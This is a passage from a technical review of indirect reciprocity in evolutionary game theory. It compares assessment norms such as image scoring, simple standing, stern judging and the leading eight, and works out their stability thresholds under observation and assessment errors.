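The resemblance arises because the helper loses c for certain, while b returns only with some probability. Among relatives, b returns at once by reaching another copy of the gene, while under reciprocity it returns later, from the recipient or from someone who knows what the helper did.

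For the two kinds of reciprocity the match is closer still. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, wrote each as a game between two types of player. For direct reciprocity the types are Tit For Tat and ALLD:

- Two Tit For Tat players help each other throughout, and each earns (b − c)/(1 − w).
- When Tit For Tat meets ALLD, only the first round produces any help. Tit For Tat loses c and ALLD gains b.
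- Two ALLD players earn 0.

For indirect reciprocity the types are discriminators and ALLD, and each player acts once as donor and once as recipient:

- Two discriminators each earn b − c.
- A discriminator helps a defector only when she does not know his reputation, which has probability 1 − q. She loses c(1 − q) on average and he gains b(1 − q).
- Two ALLD players earn 0.

Dividing the second set of payoffs by 1 − q gives (b − c)/(1 − q), −c, b and 0, which are the payoffs for direct reciprocity with q in place of w. Under direct reciprocity a defector can exploit a partner only at their first meeting, and under indirect reciprocity only when the donor has not heard of him. Cooperators resist a rare defector under indirect reciprocity if (b − c)/(1 − q) > b, which simplifies to q > c/b. The same calculation for direct reciprocity gives w > c/b. In *Correction to ‘Scaling the phase-planes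 of social dilemma strengths’*, Ito and Tanimoto (2020) recalculated their own payoffs and reached the same conclusion, so they count four distinct mechanisms among Nowak's five rules.

Under kin selection, a player's payoff includes r times her relative's payoff, so helping adds br − c whether or not the relative helps. When r > c/b, helpers therefore do better at any frequency, and even a single helper can spread. A reciprocator, by contrast, gets her cost back only from other reciprocators, so she does better only when there are enough of them.

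Nowak's derivation is short because he assumed that a known reputation reveals what type of player someone is. In his model, a discriminator who turns away a defector keeps her good reputation, whereas under image scoring she loses it and other discriminators may then refuse her. The minimum share of discriminators therefore differs between the two models. In Nowak's game it is c(1 − q)/(q(b − c)), which falls to zero as q approaches 1. The image-scoring model still requires 12% in the example above, mainly because discriminators who refuse defectors are then refused by each other. Both models give the simple rule q > c/b, but it is a more optimistic summary of the image-scoring model.

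The identical algebra also hides a practical difference between w and q. The probability of meeting the same partner again is tiny in a large population, while many people may know a stranger's reputation. Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2024), in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*, put the two mechanisms into one model of n players who meet in random pairs and both choose at once. Everyone watches every encounter, but each observer mistakes a player's action for its opposite with probability ε. Let δ be the probability that a given pair meets again. Full cooperation can be an equilibrium under direct reciprocity if and only if δ > c/b. Under indirect reciprocity the condition is

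δ > c / (b + (n − 2)((1 − 2ε)b − c))

With 50 players, b/c = 1.5 and 1% errors, direct reciprocity requires δ to exceed 0.67, while indirect reciprocity requires it to exceed only 0.04. The term 1 − 2ε plays roughly the same role as q. It is 1 when observers never err and 0 when their reports are no better than chance, and in a large population it must exceed roughly c/b. With 30% errors and the same b/c, indirect reciprocity cannot work however many times the game is repeated.

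### How unconditional helpers let defectors back in

So far the population has contained only discriminators and defectors. Unconditional helpers (ALLC) are harder to keep out. In a population of discriminators where nobody errs, everyone has a good label, so nobody refuses to help. An ALLC player who appears there behaves like the others and earns the same payoff. Selection therefore favours neither type, and their shares drift at random from one generation to the next.

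The value of a good label depends on x, the share of discriminators, because ALLC players help everybody regardless of label. The break-even share of c(2 − w)/(bwq) therefore applies here too. With b/c = 10, w = 0.9 and q = 1 again, a defector loses by refusing when discriminators make up 30% of the population and ALLC players the other 70%. But the discriminators' share can drift down to 10% while every player still helps at every opportunity, and a defector then gains by refusing. Defectors take over and stay dominant until discriminators exceed the break-even share again by chance. These are the cycles in the simulation with mutation, and they explain why removing ALLC players lengthened the helping periods.

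*The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* also finds that the same drift under image scoring ends with a population of defectors. A researcher who stops a simulation during a helping period can easily mistake drift for stability, because everyone behaves the same just before the collapse as they did a thousand generations earlier. Researchers therefore have to report the frequencies of the strategies as well as the rate of helping, over many generations.

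Frequent attacks by defectors can protect a population from this drift. Nowak and Sigmund found this in the version where the game lasts a fixed number of rounds. With exactly two rounds, both roles in each, b = 1 and c = 0.1, the outcome of an invasion depends on the share of discriminators at the time:

- Above 20%, defectors decline from the start.
- Between 11% and 20%, defectors multiply at first, at the expense of the ALLC players. The discriminators save the cost of helping the defectors in the last round, when a good label has no further use, and so they gain on ALLC. Eventually there are enough discriminators to drive the defectors out, and their share ends above 20%.
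- Below 11%, defectors take over for good.

A failed invasion thus leaves the population better defended. If defectors turn up often, one of these invasions will probably happen while discriminators make up between 11% and 20% of the population and push their share back up, but if defectors turn up rarely, the share can drift through that range before any appear. This result depends on the number of rounds being fixed. With a random number of rounds, the two thresholds coincide, the middle range disappears, and discriminators no longer have a last round in which refusing has no later consequences.

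Discriminators have a further weakness when the number of rounds is random. A discriminator who refuses a bad recipient is labelled bad and loses by it. Without errors, this matters only while defectors are around. If players sometimes fail to help by accident, there are always some bad labels, and selection itself then favours ALLC over discriminators. *A tale of two defectors* concludes that indirect reciprocity cannot rest on image scoring once errors are added, and proposes a rule based on standing instead.

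Image scoring works better if donors can choose whom to help. In the simulations of *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, image scoring with randomly assigned partners again led to cycles of cooperation and defection. When donors could pass over recipients until they found one with a positive score, cooperation was almost complete, because discriminators could avoid defectors without being seen to refuse them. *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* summarises work by Brandt and Sigmund, who kept the pairing unchanged but let the probability of knowing a player's reputation rise over time. They found that discriminators and unconditional helpers could then coexist stably.

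## Choosing a rule for judging donors and testing whether it holds

Under image scoring, a donor who refuses to help a freeloader gets the same bad label as the freeloader, while other assessment rules let her keep her good label. Most of the 256 possible assessment rules give donors no reason to follow the norm, so a researcher has to check that a rule does before building a study on it.

### A test that works for any rule

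Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase derived a general test in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*. In their model, the population is very large, and everyone sees and agrees on each player's label. In each round a player is equally likely to be a donor or a recipient, and the game lasts long enough for the share of players labelled good to settle.

A donor can face four situations, because she and the recipient may each be good or bad. In each situation, her expected gain in reputation from helping is Δv, the value of a good reputation, multiplied by how much helping rather than refusing raises her chance of a good label.

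- Helping is her best choice if (chance of a good label after helping − chance after refusing) × Δv > c.
- Refusing is her best choice if the product is less than c.

A norm is evolutionarily stable exactly when its action rule gives the best choice in all four situations. Checking those four choices is enough, because each of the 15 other action rules a deviant could follow differs from the norm's rule in at least one situation and does worse there. The test can leave out deviants who judge differently, because a rare player's opinions don't affect labels that the whole community shares.

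To use the test, one needs Δv. It is easy to find for second-order rules when donors discriminate. Compare Ann with a good label to Ann with a bad one:

1. With probability one half, she is a recipient in the next round. She gets b if she is good and nothing if she is bad. Her label stays as it was, so the advantage Δv is still ahead of her.
2. With probability one half, she is a donor. What she does depends only on the recipient's label, and so does the way observers judge it. Her old label therefore affects neither her cost nor her new label, and the advantage is over.

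So Δv = ½(b + Δv), which gives Δv = b, meaning that a good label is worth one extra benefit. The formula for image scoring, bqx · w/(2 − w), gives the same value when everyone discriminates, everyone knows all labels and the game never ends (x = q = w = 1).

Third-order rules need a longer formula, because a donor's old label can then affect her new one:

Δv = (bH − cK)/(1 − S)

H is the probability that a good player receives help minus the probability that a bad one does. K is the difference between good and bad donors in the probability of giving help. S is the difference between them in the probability of having a good label after their next turn as donor. When S is large, a bad label is hard to get rid of, so a good one is worth more. In a population of ALLD players, H and K are both 0, so Δv is 0. Refusing is then best in every situation, so defection is stable under every assessment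 rule.

### Why image scoring fails

Under image scoring, a donor gets a good label for helping and a bad one for refusing in all four situations. A good label is worth b more than a bad one (Δv = b), and b is greater than c, so helping is the best choice even when the recipient is bad. With b = 3 and c = 1, a discriminator who refuses to help a freeloader saves 1 but loses a label worth 3.

In *Evolution of cooperation through indirect reciprocity* (2001), Leimar and Hammerstein objected that a selfish donor under image scoring should look after her own score and has no reason to care about the recipient's. The same incentive explains why, in Panchanathan and Boyd's *A tale of two defectors*, ALLC players do better than discriminators once intended help sometimes fails, and ALLD players eventually take over.

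Sigmund's version of the model shows why the takeover is hard to avoid. As ALLC players spread, fewer donors look at labels, so the value of a good label, Δv, falls. When Δv has fallen to c, ALLC players stop gaining on the discriminators, and the two types can coexist. But refusing a good recipient then no longer lowers a player's payoff, so defectors do as well as everyone else. Sigmund concludes that such a population may cooperate for some time, until random shocks lead everyone to defect.

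Image scoring also lets errors accumulate, even if every player helps only recipients labelled good. Suppose a share h of players are labelled good and 1% of intended help fails. Donors earn a good label only by helping, so after a round in which everyone has one turn as donor, the share labelled good is 0.99h. It halves about every 69 rounds and approaches zero. If help never fails but observers sometimes assign the wrong label, the share settles at one half, however rare the mistakes are.

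Assigning labels probabilistically does not make the rule stable. Suppose observers give a good label with some probability after helping and a lower probability after refusing. If they ignore the recipient's label, the difference between these probabilities, D, is the same for good and bad recipients. A discriminator needs Db > c to have a reason to help the good and Db < c to have a reason to refuse the bad, and both cannot hold. In *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules*, Murase and Hilbe (2023) reach the same conclusion for first-order rules in general, since the minimum and maximum b/c for stability coincide.

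### Generous scoring

What first-order rules can do is meet both conditions halfway, with Db = c exactly. Schmid and colleagues (2021) proposed such a rule and called it generous scoring. A donor who helps always gets a good label, and a donor who refuses gets one with probability

1 − c/b

With b = 3 and c = 1, observers forgive two refusals in three. Refusing saves the donor 1 but loses her a good label, worth 3, with probability one third, so she does equally well by giving or refusing. If observers also assign the wrong label with probability μ, they must forgive with probability 1 − c/((1 − 2μ)b) to keep these payoffs equal.

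Glynatsi and colleagues call a norm of this kind an equalizer, because it gives every player who deviates the same payoff as the residents. They checked this in a population that uses generous scoring, with b = 1, c = 0.1 and μ = 0.01. Players who always help, never help, or help only bad recipients earned the same as the discriminators. Equalizers need not be first-order. Under their "cautious scoring", a donor gets a good label with probability 1 − c/((1 − 2μ)b) after refusing a good recipient, and with probability c/((1 − 2μ)b) after helping a bad one. A donor who refuses a bad recipient always gets a bad label.

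Generous scoring produces much more help than cautious scoring. With the same numbers, about 99% of players are good under generous scoring, while the share settles at one half under cautious scoring, for the same reason as under image scoring.

Generous scoring gives donors no reason to discriminate unless b/c exactly matches the value observers assume. Suppose c is 1 and observers forgive two refusals in three because they believe that b is 3. If b is 2.9, a refusal loses the donor 0.97 on average and saves 1, so donors should refuse everybody. If b is 3.1, a refusal loses 1.03 and they should help everybody. Even at exactly 3, a deviant loses nothing and can spread by chance. A simulation that uses generous scoring should therefore also be run with b/c slightly off its assumed value.

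### One accident under three rules

Second-order rules avoid the dilemma because observers can treat a refusal differently according to who was refused. Two of them have become standard:

- **Simple standing.** A donor gets a bad label only if she refuses a good recipient. Sigmund calls this the mild rule.
- **Stern judging.** A donor gets a bad label if she refuses a good recipient or helps a bad one.

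Suppose everyone starts with a good reputation and discriminates, except Dan, who always helps. Ann intends to help Bob but fails by accident. The table shows what happens next.

| Encounter | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann fails to help Bob | Ann becomes bad | Ann becomes bad | Ann becomes bad |
| Carol refuses Ann | Carol becomes bad | Carol stays good | Carol stays good |
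| Dan helps Ann | Dan stays good | Dan stays good | Dan becomes bad |
| Eve meets Carol | Eve refuses and becomes bad | Eve helps and stays good | Eve helps and stays good |
| Finn meets Dan | Finn helps and stays good | Finn helps and stays good | Finn refuses and stays good |
| Ann helps Gus, who is good | Ann becomes good | Ann becomes good | Ann becomes good |
| Bad at the end | Carol and Eve | nobody | Dan |

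Under image scoring, Ann's accident leads to bad labels for two people who followed the norm, and Carol loses a benefit for refusing a player everyone thought was bad. Under simple standing, only Ann gets a bad label. Under stern judging, Dan also gets one for helping a bad player, but Finn can refuse him without getting a bad label, so the labels stop spreading there.

Simple standing and stern judging both pass the stability test. Helping a good recipient rather than refusing raises the donor's chance of a good label from 0 to 1 under both rules. Since 1 × b > c, helping is best. When the recipient is bad, helping rather than refusing leaves that chance unchanged under simple standing and lowers it from 1 to 0 under stern judging. The resulting change in benefit is 0 or −b, neither of which exceeds c, so refusing is best.

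### The leading eight

Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched for all such rules. In 2004, Ohtsuki and Iwasa, in *How should we define goodness?*, went through all 4,096 combinations of an assessment rule and an action rule. They looked for combinations that are evolutionarily stable and keep helping at a high level, even though donors sometimes fail to help and observers sometimes report wrongly. Eight assessment rules, each with its own action rule, came out of the search, and they became known as the leading eight. All eight have these entries in common:

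| Donor | Recipient | Donor's action | Label if she helps | Label if she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | helps | good | bad |
| good | bad | refuses | differs | good |
| bad | good | helps | good | bad |
| bad | bad | differs | differs | differs |

The stability test explains the pattern. When errors are rare, almost everybody is good, and the following has to hold:

1. Good donors must refuse bad recipients. If they helped them, a bad label would cost nothing.
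2. A good donor who refuses a good recipient must get a bad label, and one who helps must stay good. Otherwise she would have no reason to pay c.
3. Bad labels must disappear faster than they spread. A bad player is a recipient as often as she is a donor. On her turns as recipient, others refuse her, and on her turns as donor she can clear her name. So a refusal must not harm the donor who refuses her, and she must regain a good label by doing what the norm asks. Under image scoring the refusal does harm the donor. Each bad label therefore creates one more, on average, before it goes away.
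4. If bad donors have to help good recipients to regain a good label, refusing must leave them bad.

That leaves three judgments open, which gives 2³ = 8 rules. The verdict on a good donor who helps a bad recipient doesn't matter for stability, because refusing keeps her label good and doesn't reduce her payoff. The two verdicts on a bad donor who meets a bad recipient hardly matter when errors are rare, because such meetings almost never happen.

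| Rule | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor refuses bad recipient | Bad donor's action towards bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, standing | good | good | bad | helps |
| L2, consistent standing | bad | good | bad | helps |
| L3, simple standing | good | good | good | refuses |
| L4 | good | bad | good | refuses |
| L5 | bad | good | good | refuses |
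| L6, stern judging | bad | bad | good | refuses |
| L7, staying | good | bad | bad | refuses |
| L8, judging | bad | bad | bad | refuses |

The last column follows from the two before it. A bad donor helps a bad recipient only if helping will make her good and refusing will not, as under L1 and L2. L3 and L6 are the only second-order rules in the table, because only their verdicts are the same for good and bad donors. Oddly, as Sigmund remarks, a bad player under these rules earns a good label by refusing another bad player.

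Researchers use the names of these rules loosely. "Standing" can mean L1, which takes the donor's own label into account, or L3, which does not, so a study should include the full table of verdicts along with the name.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2006), in *The leading eight*, summed up the entries common to the successful norms as nice, retaliatory, apologetic and forgiving. Players in good standing help each other. They refuse to help anyone who has wrongly refused others, and no one blames them for it. An offender apologises by helping a good player at cost c, and the others then forgive her.

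When errors are rare, Δv is b under all of the leading eight rules, and helping a good recipient is certain to change the donor's label. The rules are therefore stable whenever b > c, which is true of every donation game.

*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) applies the same logic to larger groups playing the public goods game, in which players can pay into a common pool that is multiplied and shared out. It identifies 128 successful assessment rules. Under all of them, players should contribute when everyone else in the group is good, and a good player should withhold her contribution when exactly one of the others is bad. These shared features fix five entries in the table of verdicts and leave seven free, which gives 2⁷ = 128 rules.

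### Forgiveness without apology

A bad player could also regain her good label without helping anyone. Murase and Hilbe found 16 further norms that allow this, which they named the secondary sixteen. These norms treat good donors as the leading eight do, but a bad donor refuses to help a good recipient and gets a good label for it. Four verdicts can each be good or bad, which gives 2⁴ = 16 norms. Together with the leading eight, these are all the norms that are stable and fully cooperative when errors are rare, verdicts are certain and only donors' labels change. Raising b/c adds no others.

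The secondary sixteen are stable only if b > 2c. To see why, suppose Ann is good and refuses a good recipient. She saves c and becomes bad. Before her next turn as donor she can expect one turn as recipient, and there she loses b. What happens on her next turn as donor depends on the norm:

- Under the leading eight, she has to help a good recipient to clear her name, which costs her c. She would have paid c on that turn anyway if she had stayed good. Her refusal has saved her c in all and cost her b.
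- Under the secondary sixteen, she refuses again and the others forgive her. She has now saved c twice and still lost b only once.

Under the secondary sixteen, a bad label saves its holder c, so Δv, the advantage of a good label over a bad one, is b − c rather than b. The test Δv > c then becomes b > 2c. With b = 3 and c = 1, refusing to help leaves Ann 2 worse off under the leading eight and 1 worse off under the secondary sixteen. With b = 1.5, refusing leaves her 0.5 worse off under the leading eight but 0.5 better off under the secondary sixteen.

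Slower forgiveness lowers the threshold. Suppose a bad donor who refuses a good recipient regains a good label only with probability p. Under one such variant, Murase and Hilbe get the condition b/c > 1 + p, so the threshold is the familiar 2 at p = 1 and falls to 1.1 at p = 0.1. But a lower p also means that players who lost their good labels by accident stay bad for longer.

Murase and Hilbe also let observers change the recipient's label. Under some of these norms, a bad player becomes good again once somebody refuses to help her. Errors then lead to fewer refusals, but a bad label may now end on its holder's next turn in either role, so she can expect to lose only b/2, and the norm again needs b > 2c. They calculated how often players refuse when intended help fails 0.1% of the time and observers mislabel donors and recipients at the same rate. Players refuse in about 0.4% of encounters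 under the original leading eight, 0.7% under the secondary sixteen, and 0.25 to 0.3% under the variants of the leading eight that clear the recipient's label after a refusal.

They suggest that human norms may have evolved where b/c was low, since costly apologies are common across cultures. That is a conjecture, because the model shows only that such norms would have an advantage there.

### How many errors a rule can bear

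The threshold b > c holds when errors are almost absent. Glynatsi and colleagues calculate what happens when they are not, with three kinds of error:

- An **assessment error**, with probability μ, gives a player the opposite of the label she should get. Because assessment is public, everyone then shares the same wrong label.
- An **implementation error**, with probability μₑ, turns intended help into a refusal, for instance because the donor lacks the means. Intended refusals always succeed.
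- A **perception error**, with probability ε, makes observers take a refusal for help. Defectors have an incentive to cause such errors. The formula below leaves out the opposite mistake, taking help for a refusal.

For simple standing and stern judging, the condition for stability is

b/c > 1/((1 − 2μ)(1 − μₑ)(1 − ε))

Suppose all three rates are 10% and Ann meets a good recipient. If she refuses, observers see the refusal 90% of the time and mistakenly call her good in 10% of those cases. The other 10% of the time, they think she helped and call her good in 90% of those cases. Her chance of a good label is therefore 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. If she tries to help, she succeeds 90% of the time and then gets a good label with probability 0.9. She fails the other 10% of the time and then gets one with probability 0.18. Her chance of a good label is therefore 0.81 + 0.018 = 0.828.

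Intending to help raises her chance of a good label by 0.648. It costs her 0.9c on average, because her help sometimes fails, and a good label is worth 0.9b, because other players' help sometimes fails too. The factors of 0.9 cancel, so she needs 0.648b > c, or b/c > 1.54.

| Rate of each kind of error | Minimum b/c |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.04 |
| 5% | 1.23 |
| 10% | 1.54 |
| 20% | 2.60 |
| 30% | 5.10 |

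Assessment errors do more harm than the other two kinds. At a rate of 10%, assessment errors alone raise the minimum to 1.25, while either of the other kinds alone raises it to 1.11. At 50%, labels are random and no benefit is large enough.

Stability is also a poor guide to how much people help. With all three rates at 10% and b/c above the threshold, about 84% of players are good under simple standing and 83% under stern judging. A tenth of intended help fails, so donors help in only about three of four encounters.

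### Same threshold, different losses

The threshold is the same for simple standing and stern judging because it comes from encounters with good recipients, where observers judge donors the same way under both rules. Yet several earlier simulation studies had found stern judging to be the most successful of the leading eight. To look for the reason, Glynatsi and colleagues examined how much deviants lose under each rule. They set all three error rates to 10%, fixed b at 1 and c at 0.2 or 0.6, and compared residents' payoffs with the average payoff of the 15 possible deviants. Deviants lost more under stern judging at both values of c.

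Simple standing and stern judging differ when a donor helps a bad recipient. With b = 3, c = 1 and no errors in that interaction, she loses 1 under simple standing, the cost of helping. Under stern judging she also loses her good label, which is worth 3, for a total loss of 4. ALLC players lose the most this way. If all error rates are 1%, about 2% of recipients are bad, and an ALLC player falls behind the discriminators by roughly 0.02 per turn as donor under simple standing and 0.08 under stern judging. The loss under simple standing is so small that ALLC players can multiply by chance, which makes it easier for defectors to spread.

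Glynatsi and colleagues found that a third rule, L7 or "staying", tolerates errors best and has the widest range of stability. Under L7, a bad donor who meets a bad recipient remains bad whatever she does, so bad labels last longer and good ones are more valuable. With all rates at 10%, the paper's formula gives a minimum b/c of about 1.31 for L7, compared with 1.54 for the two second-order rules. But observers have to keep track of the donor's old label as well as the recipient's.

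The choice of rule therefore depends on the study. The threshold matters when b/c is low or errors are common. The size of deviants' losses matters in simulations with small populations or weak selection, where deviants that lose little can spread widely by chance.

### Checking a new rule

For a rule that is not on these lists, Murase and Hilbe describe a procedure that a short program can carry out:

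1. Write down the action rule and the chance of a good label in each of the eight cases (donor good or bad, recipient good or bad, help or refusal). Include the errors, which they set at 0.1% each.
2. Find the share h of good players at which the share no longer changes. If R(GB) is the chance that a good donor who meets a bad recipient and follows the norm gets a good label, and likewise for the other pairs, then h = h²R(GG) + h(1 − h)[R(GB) + R(BG)] + (1 − h)²R(BB).
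3. Calculate from h how often donors help. Murase and Hilbe discard any norm under which they help in less than 98% of encounters.
4. For each of the 15 other action rules, calculate how often a rare deviant is good, how often she helps and how often others help her. This gives the range of b/c in which she earns less than the residents.
5. The norm is stable at every b/c that lies in all 15 ranges.

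Step 3 is easy to forget. Suppose a donor who meets a good recipient is labelled good if she helps and bad if she refuses, while a donor who meets a bad recipient is labelled bad whatever she does. This rule is evolutionarily stable. Helping good recipients is worth b and costs c, and helping bad recipients can't improve her label, so she does better to refuse them. But each donor who refuses a bad recipient becomes bad herself. With assessment errors of 1%, the share of good labels settles at one half, so half of all encounters end in refusal and half of the possible gains are lost.

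### Competition between rules

These results all concern a population that judges by one rule. Sigmund describes a population in which some players judge by simple standing and others by stern judging, so one group can consider a player good while the other considers the same player bad. If there are no other types, neither group has an advantage and any mixture can persist. If some players always help or never help, the population ends up either with defectors only or with a stable mixture of the two rules. Stern judging has a slight edge, since it gains on simple standing whenever the two are equally common.

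This comparison assumes that every player sees every encounter. The ranking of the two rules changes sharply when players miss some encounters and form private opinions.

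## When observers see little, make mistakes or disagree

Most of the thresholds so far assume that everyone shares the same opinion of each player. If players miss some acts or judge them differently, helping can collapse even when b and c stay the same.

### Few observers

Nowak and Sigmund tested what happens when few players see each act, in runs where only the recipient and about ten randomly chosen players saw what the donor did. Each player kept her own list of scores and gave a score of 0 to anyone she knew nothing about. The benefit b was 1, the cost c was 0.1, and players had an average of ten turns as donor per generation. The third column is calculated from this set-up.

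| Group size | Share of the group that sees an act | Encounters in which the donor has seen the recipient act before | Frequency of cooperative strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | about 80% | 90% |
| 50 | 20% | about 57% | 47% |
| 100 | 10% | about 37% | 18% |

The condition q > c/b held in all three groups. Even in the largest, donors knew something about recipients far more often than the 10% that c/b required, yet defecting strategies dominated that group. The condition ignores the drift towards unconditional helpers, and a defector in a group of 100 can get plenty of help from donors who have never seen her refuse.

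Observers can see little in two senses, which affect the threshold differently. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* compares them for public reputations. Suppose that the game is long and that everyone discriminates, judges by simple standing and makes no errors.

- **Acts go unseen.** With probability 1 − q nobody sees what Ann does, and she keeps her old label. Helping then affects her label only with probability q, but a label lasts longer, so a good one is worth b/q instead of b. The product is still b, and the condition remains b > c.
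- **Labels go unread.** Everyone's label is up to date, but a donor knows it only with probability q and otherwise helps. A good label is then worth only qb, which gives the familiar condition q > c/b.

A study that reports "50% observability" without specifying which of these applies leaves the threshold undefined. The first result also explains why *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, in which reputations can take any value on a scale, found that missing observations mainly affect how fast the population settles.

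### How one mistake becomes many

In both cases above, players who know someone's label agree on it. Under private assessment, each player keeps her own opinions, and two players who watch the same act can judge it in opposite ways. Suppose everyone initially considers everyone good.

1. Ann helps Bob. Carol misperceives this as a refusal and now considers Ann bad. Everyone else considers her good.
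2. Carol meets Ann as a donor and refuses. In her own eyes this is justified, but the others saw her refuse a good player, so they consider Carol bad.
3. Dan refuses Carol. The others approve, but Carol still considers herself good, and she now considers Dan bad.
4. Eve helps Ann. Whether Carol approves depends on the rule. Under simple standing, anyone who helps is good, so all observers agree about Eve. Under stern judging, Carol thinks that Eve has helped a bad player and considers her bad.

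After the first three steps, one mistake has led to disagreements about three people, even though nobody has broken the norm. The rules give different results at the fourth step. Under simple standing, helping someone ends any disagreement about the helper. Under stern judging, two observers who disagree about the recipient will also disagree about the donor, whether or not she helps, unless one of them makes another mistake.

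This makes it possible to calculate how fast opinions fall apart under stern judging. Let d be the chance that two observers disagree about a random player, and let each of them assign the wrong label with probability 2%. Exactly one of them errs with probability 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 3.9%. After the next judgement, they disagree if they disagreed about the recipient and this did not happen, or if they agreed and it did:

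new d = d(1 − 0.039) + (1 − d)(0.039)

Starting from full agreement, disagreement d reaches about 28% when everyone has been a donor ten times and 46% after thirty times. It settles at 50%, however rare the errors are, and opinions are then effectively random. Discriminators give and receive help half the time and earn (b − c)/2 on average, while defectors receive help half the time without giving any and earn b/2.

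### The leading eight under private assessment

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, tested the leading eight under these conditions. Their population had 50 players, with b = 5 and c = 1. Each bystander saw an act with probability 0.9 and, if they saw it, misperceived it with probability 0.05. Players could follow one of the eight norms, always help or never help, and tended to copy those who earned more. Rare mutations reintroduced lost strategies.

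Fujimoto and Ohtsuki asked instead whether a population that already follows a norm can resist rare deviants. In *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023), they calculated the distribution of opinions in a large population where everybody sees every act but judges it privately. They then compared residents' payoffs with those of ALLC and ALLD players. The table compares the two studies.

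| Rule | Share of time the norm prevails at b/c = 5 (Hilbe and colleagues) | Help among its followers, small errors (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki) | b/c at which it resists ALLC and ALLD, small errors (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, standing | 30% | almost full | 1 to 2 |
| L2, consistent standing | 89% | about 80% | a wider range |
| L3, simple standing | 0.5% | almost full | 1 to 2 |
| L4 | 0.1% | almost full | 1 to 2 |
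| L5 | 0.5% | about 80% | a wider range |
| L6, stern judging | 0% | half | never |
| L7, staying | 24% | almost full | 1 to 2 |
| L8, judging | 50%, without any help | less than half | only above roughly 5 to 10 |

How observers judge a good donor who helps a bad recipient hardly matters when opinions are public, but it explains most of the right-hand side. Under L1, L3, L4 and L7, they judge her good. Observers who disagree about the recipient then still agree about the donor, so errors don't spread. But ALLC players look as good as anyone else, so they invade when b/c is high. Under L2 and L5, observers judge her bad. This lets them identify ALLC players, but disagreements spread until a bad donor helps somebody and everyone judges her good again. Under L6 and L8, observers judge any donor who helps a bad recipient as bad, whatever her own label, so disagreements keep accumulating.

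In the simulations, L3 to L6 had a further weakness because defectors can earn good labels under these rules by refusing to help each other. In a population with equal numbers of ALLC, ALLD and norm followers, the norm followers considered 31% of the defectors good under L3 and L4, 42% under L5 and 50% under L6. Once defectors had taken over, these norms had practically no chance of returning.

L2 did best, prevailing 89% of the time, but its followers helped less often than that figure suggests. They recover slowly from any single disagreement, and new errors occur in the meantime. Even when everyone saw every act, they helped each other in less than 70% of encounters once the error rate exceeded 5%. Hilbe and colleagues also found that L2 can lose to mutants whose strategy differs from it in a single entry.

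Simple standing looks very poor in one column and good in the next two. One reason is that b/c = 5 lies outside its stable range, but simple standing still produced little help when Hilbe and colleagues varied b. The other reason is that the studies test different things. A norm can resist rare deviants and still lose most of the time in a population of 50, where deviants sometimes spread by chance. Defection can then take over easily, since a single ALLD player takes over an ALLC population with probability 0.67 in these simulations. Readers therefore need the results of both tests.

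### Which deviants the study allows

An earlier analysis found simple standing stable over a much wider range of b/c. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) let all 16 second-order assessment rules compete, with every player helping those she considers good. Only three rules could be stable. Under one, everybody is considered bad, so nobody helps. Under another, shunning, anyone who meets a bad recipient is labelled bad, whatever she does. Shunning is stable only in a narrow range of b/c, and when error rates are small its followers help about as rarely as they make mistakes. The third, simple standing, produces nearly full cooperation. Its range of b/c grows as errors become rarer, which seems to contradict the upper limit of 2.

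The contradiction comes from the deviants. In the competition among 16 rules, the unconditional helper is a player who judges everyone good. But she makes assessment errors like everybody else, so she sometimes refuses a good player and loses her own label. The ALLC player in the other analysis ignores labels and never refuses by misjudgement. The equations of the two models give these upper limits on b/c for simple standing:

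| Assessment error | Against a player who judges everyone good but errs | Against a player who always helps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 26 | 2.0 |
| 5% | about 6.4 | 2.0 |
| 10% | about 4.4 | 2.2 |

The two columns have the same payoffs, norm and error rate, but they consider different sets of deviants. A claim that simple standing "is stable up to b/c = 26" would be correct for the first set and wrong by a factor of 13 for the second. The second set is safer to use because it includes players who ignore reputations altogether, which is the easiest strategy to adopt.

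### Why agreement sets the threshold

The limit of 2 has a simple explanation, which comes out of the most general treatment so far. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, put public and private assessment into one model by measuring how far opinions agree. Two numbers do the work:

- h_G is the chance that another player considers Bob good, given that Ann does.
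- h_B is the chance that another player considers Bob good, given that Ann considers him bad.

Under public assessment, h_G = 1 and h_B = 0. If opinions are independent, h_G = h_B, because Ann's opinion carries no information about anyone else's.

Take simple standing with assessment errors at rate μ. Ann's help can improve her label only in the eyes of observers who consider Bob good, because the others would call her good either way. If she considers Bob good herself, helping is therefore worth (1 − 2μ)h_G·b to her. If she considers him bad, it is worth (1 − 2μ)h_B·b. The norm asks her to help in the first case and refuse in the second, and she has reason to do both only if

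1/((1 − 2μ)h_G) < b/c < 1/((1 − 2μ)h_B)

Suppose everybody sees every act and errors are rare. About half of the players whom Ann considers bad are people she alone has misjudged. The other half are people whom almost everyone considers bad, mostly because they misjudged a recipient and refused to help him. So h_B is about one half, and the upper limit is 2. With b = 3 and c = 1, Ann does better by helping people she considers bad, because a given observer has an even chance of disagreeing with her and holding a refusal against her.

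If opinions are independent, the lower and upper limits on b/c coincide. Murase and Hilbe prove this for every second-order norm when a single random player observes each act. Except under generous scoring, a player then does best by always helping or always refusing, depending on b/c. The result does not rule out stable mixtures of strategies, and earlier studies found that simple standing and ALLC can together resist invasion by ALLD. Nobody knows whether such mixtures remain stable against a wider set of alternative strategies.

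Agreement is necessary, but Murase and Hilbe do not show that it is enough, because they also consider only deviants who judge like everyone else.

### Remedies

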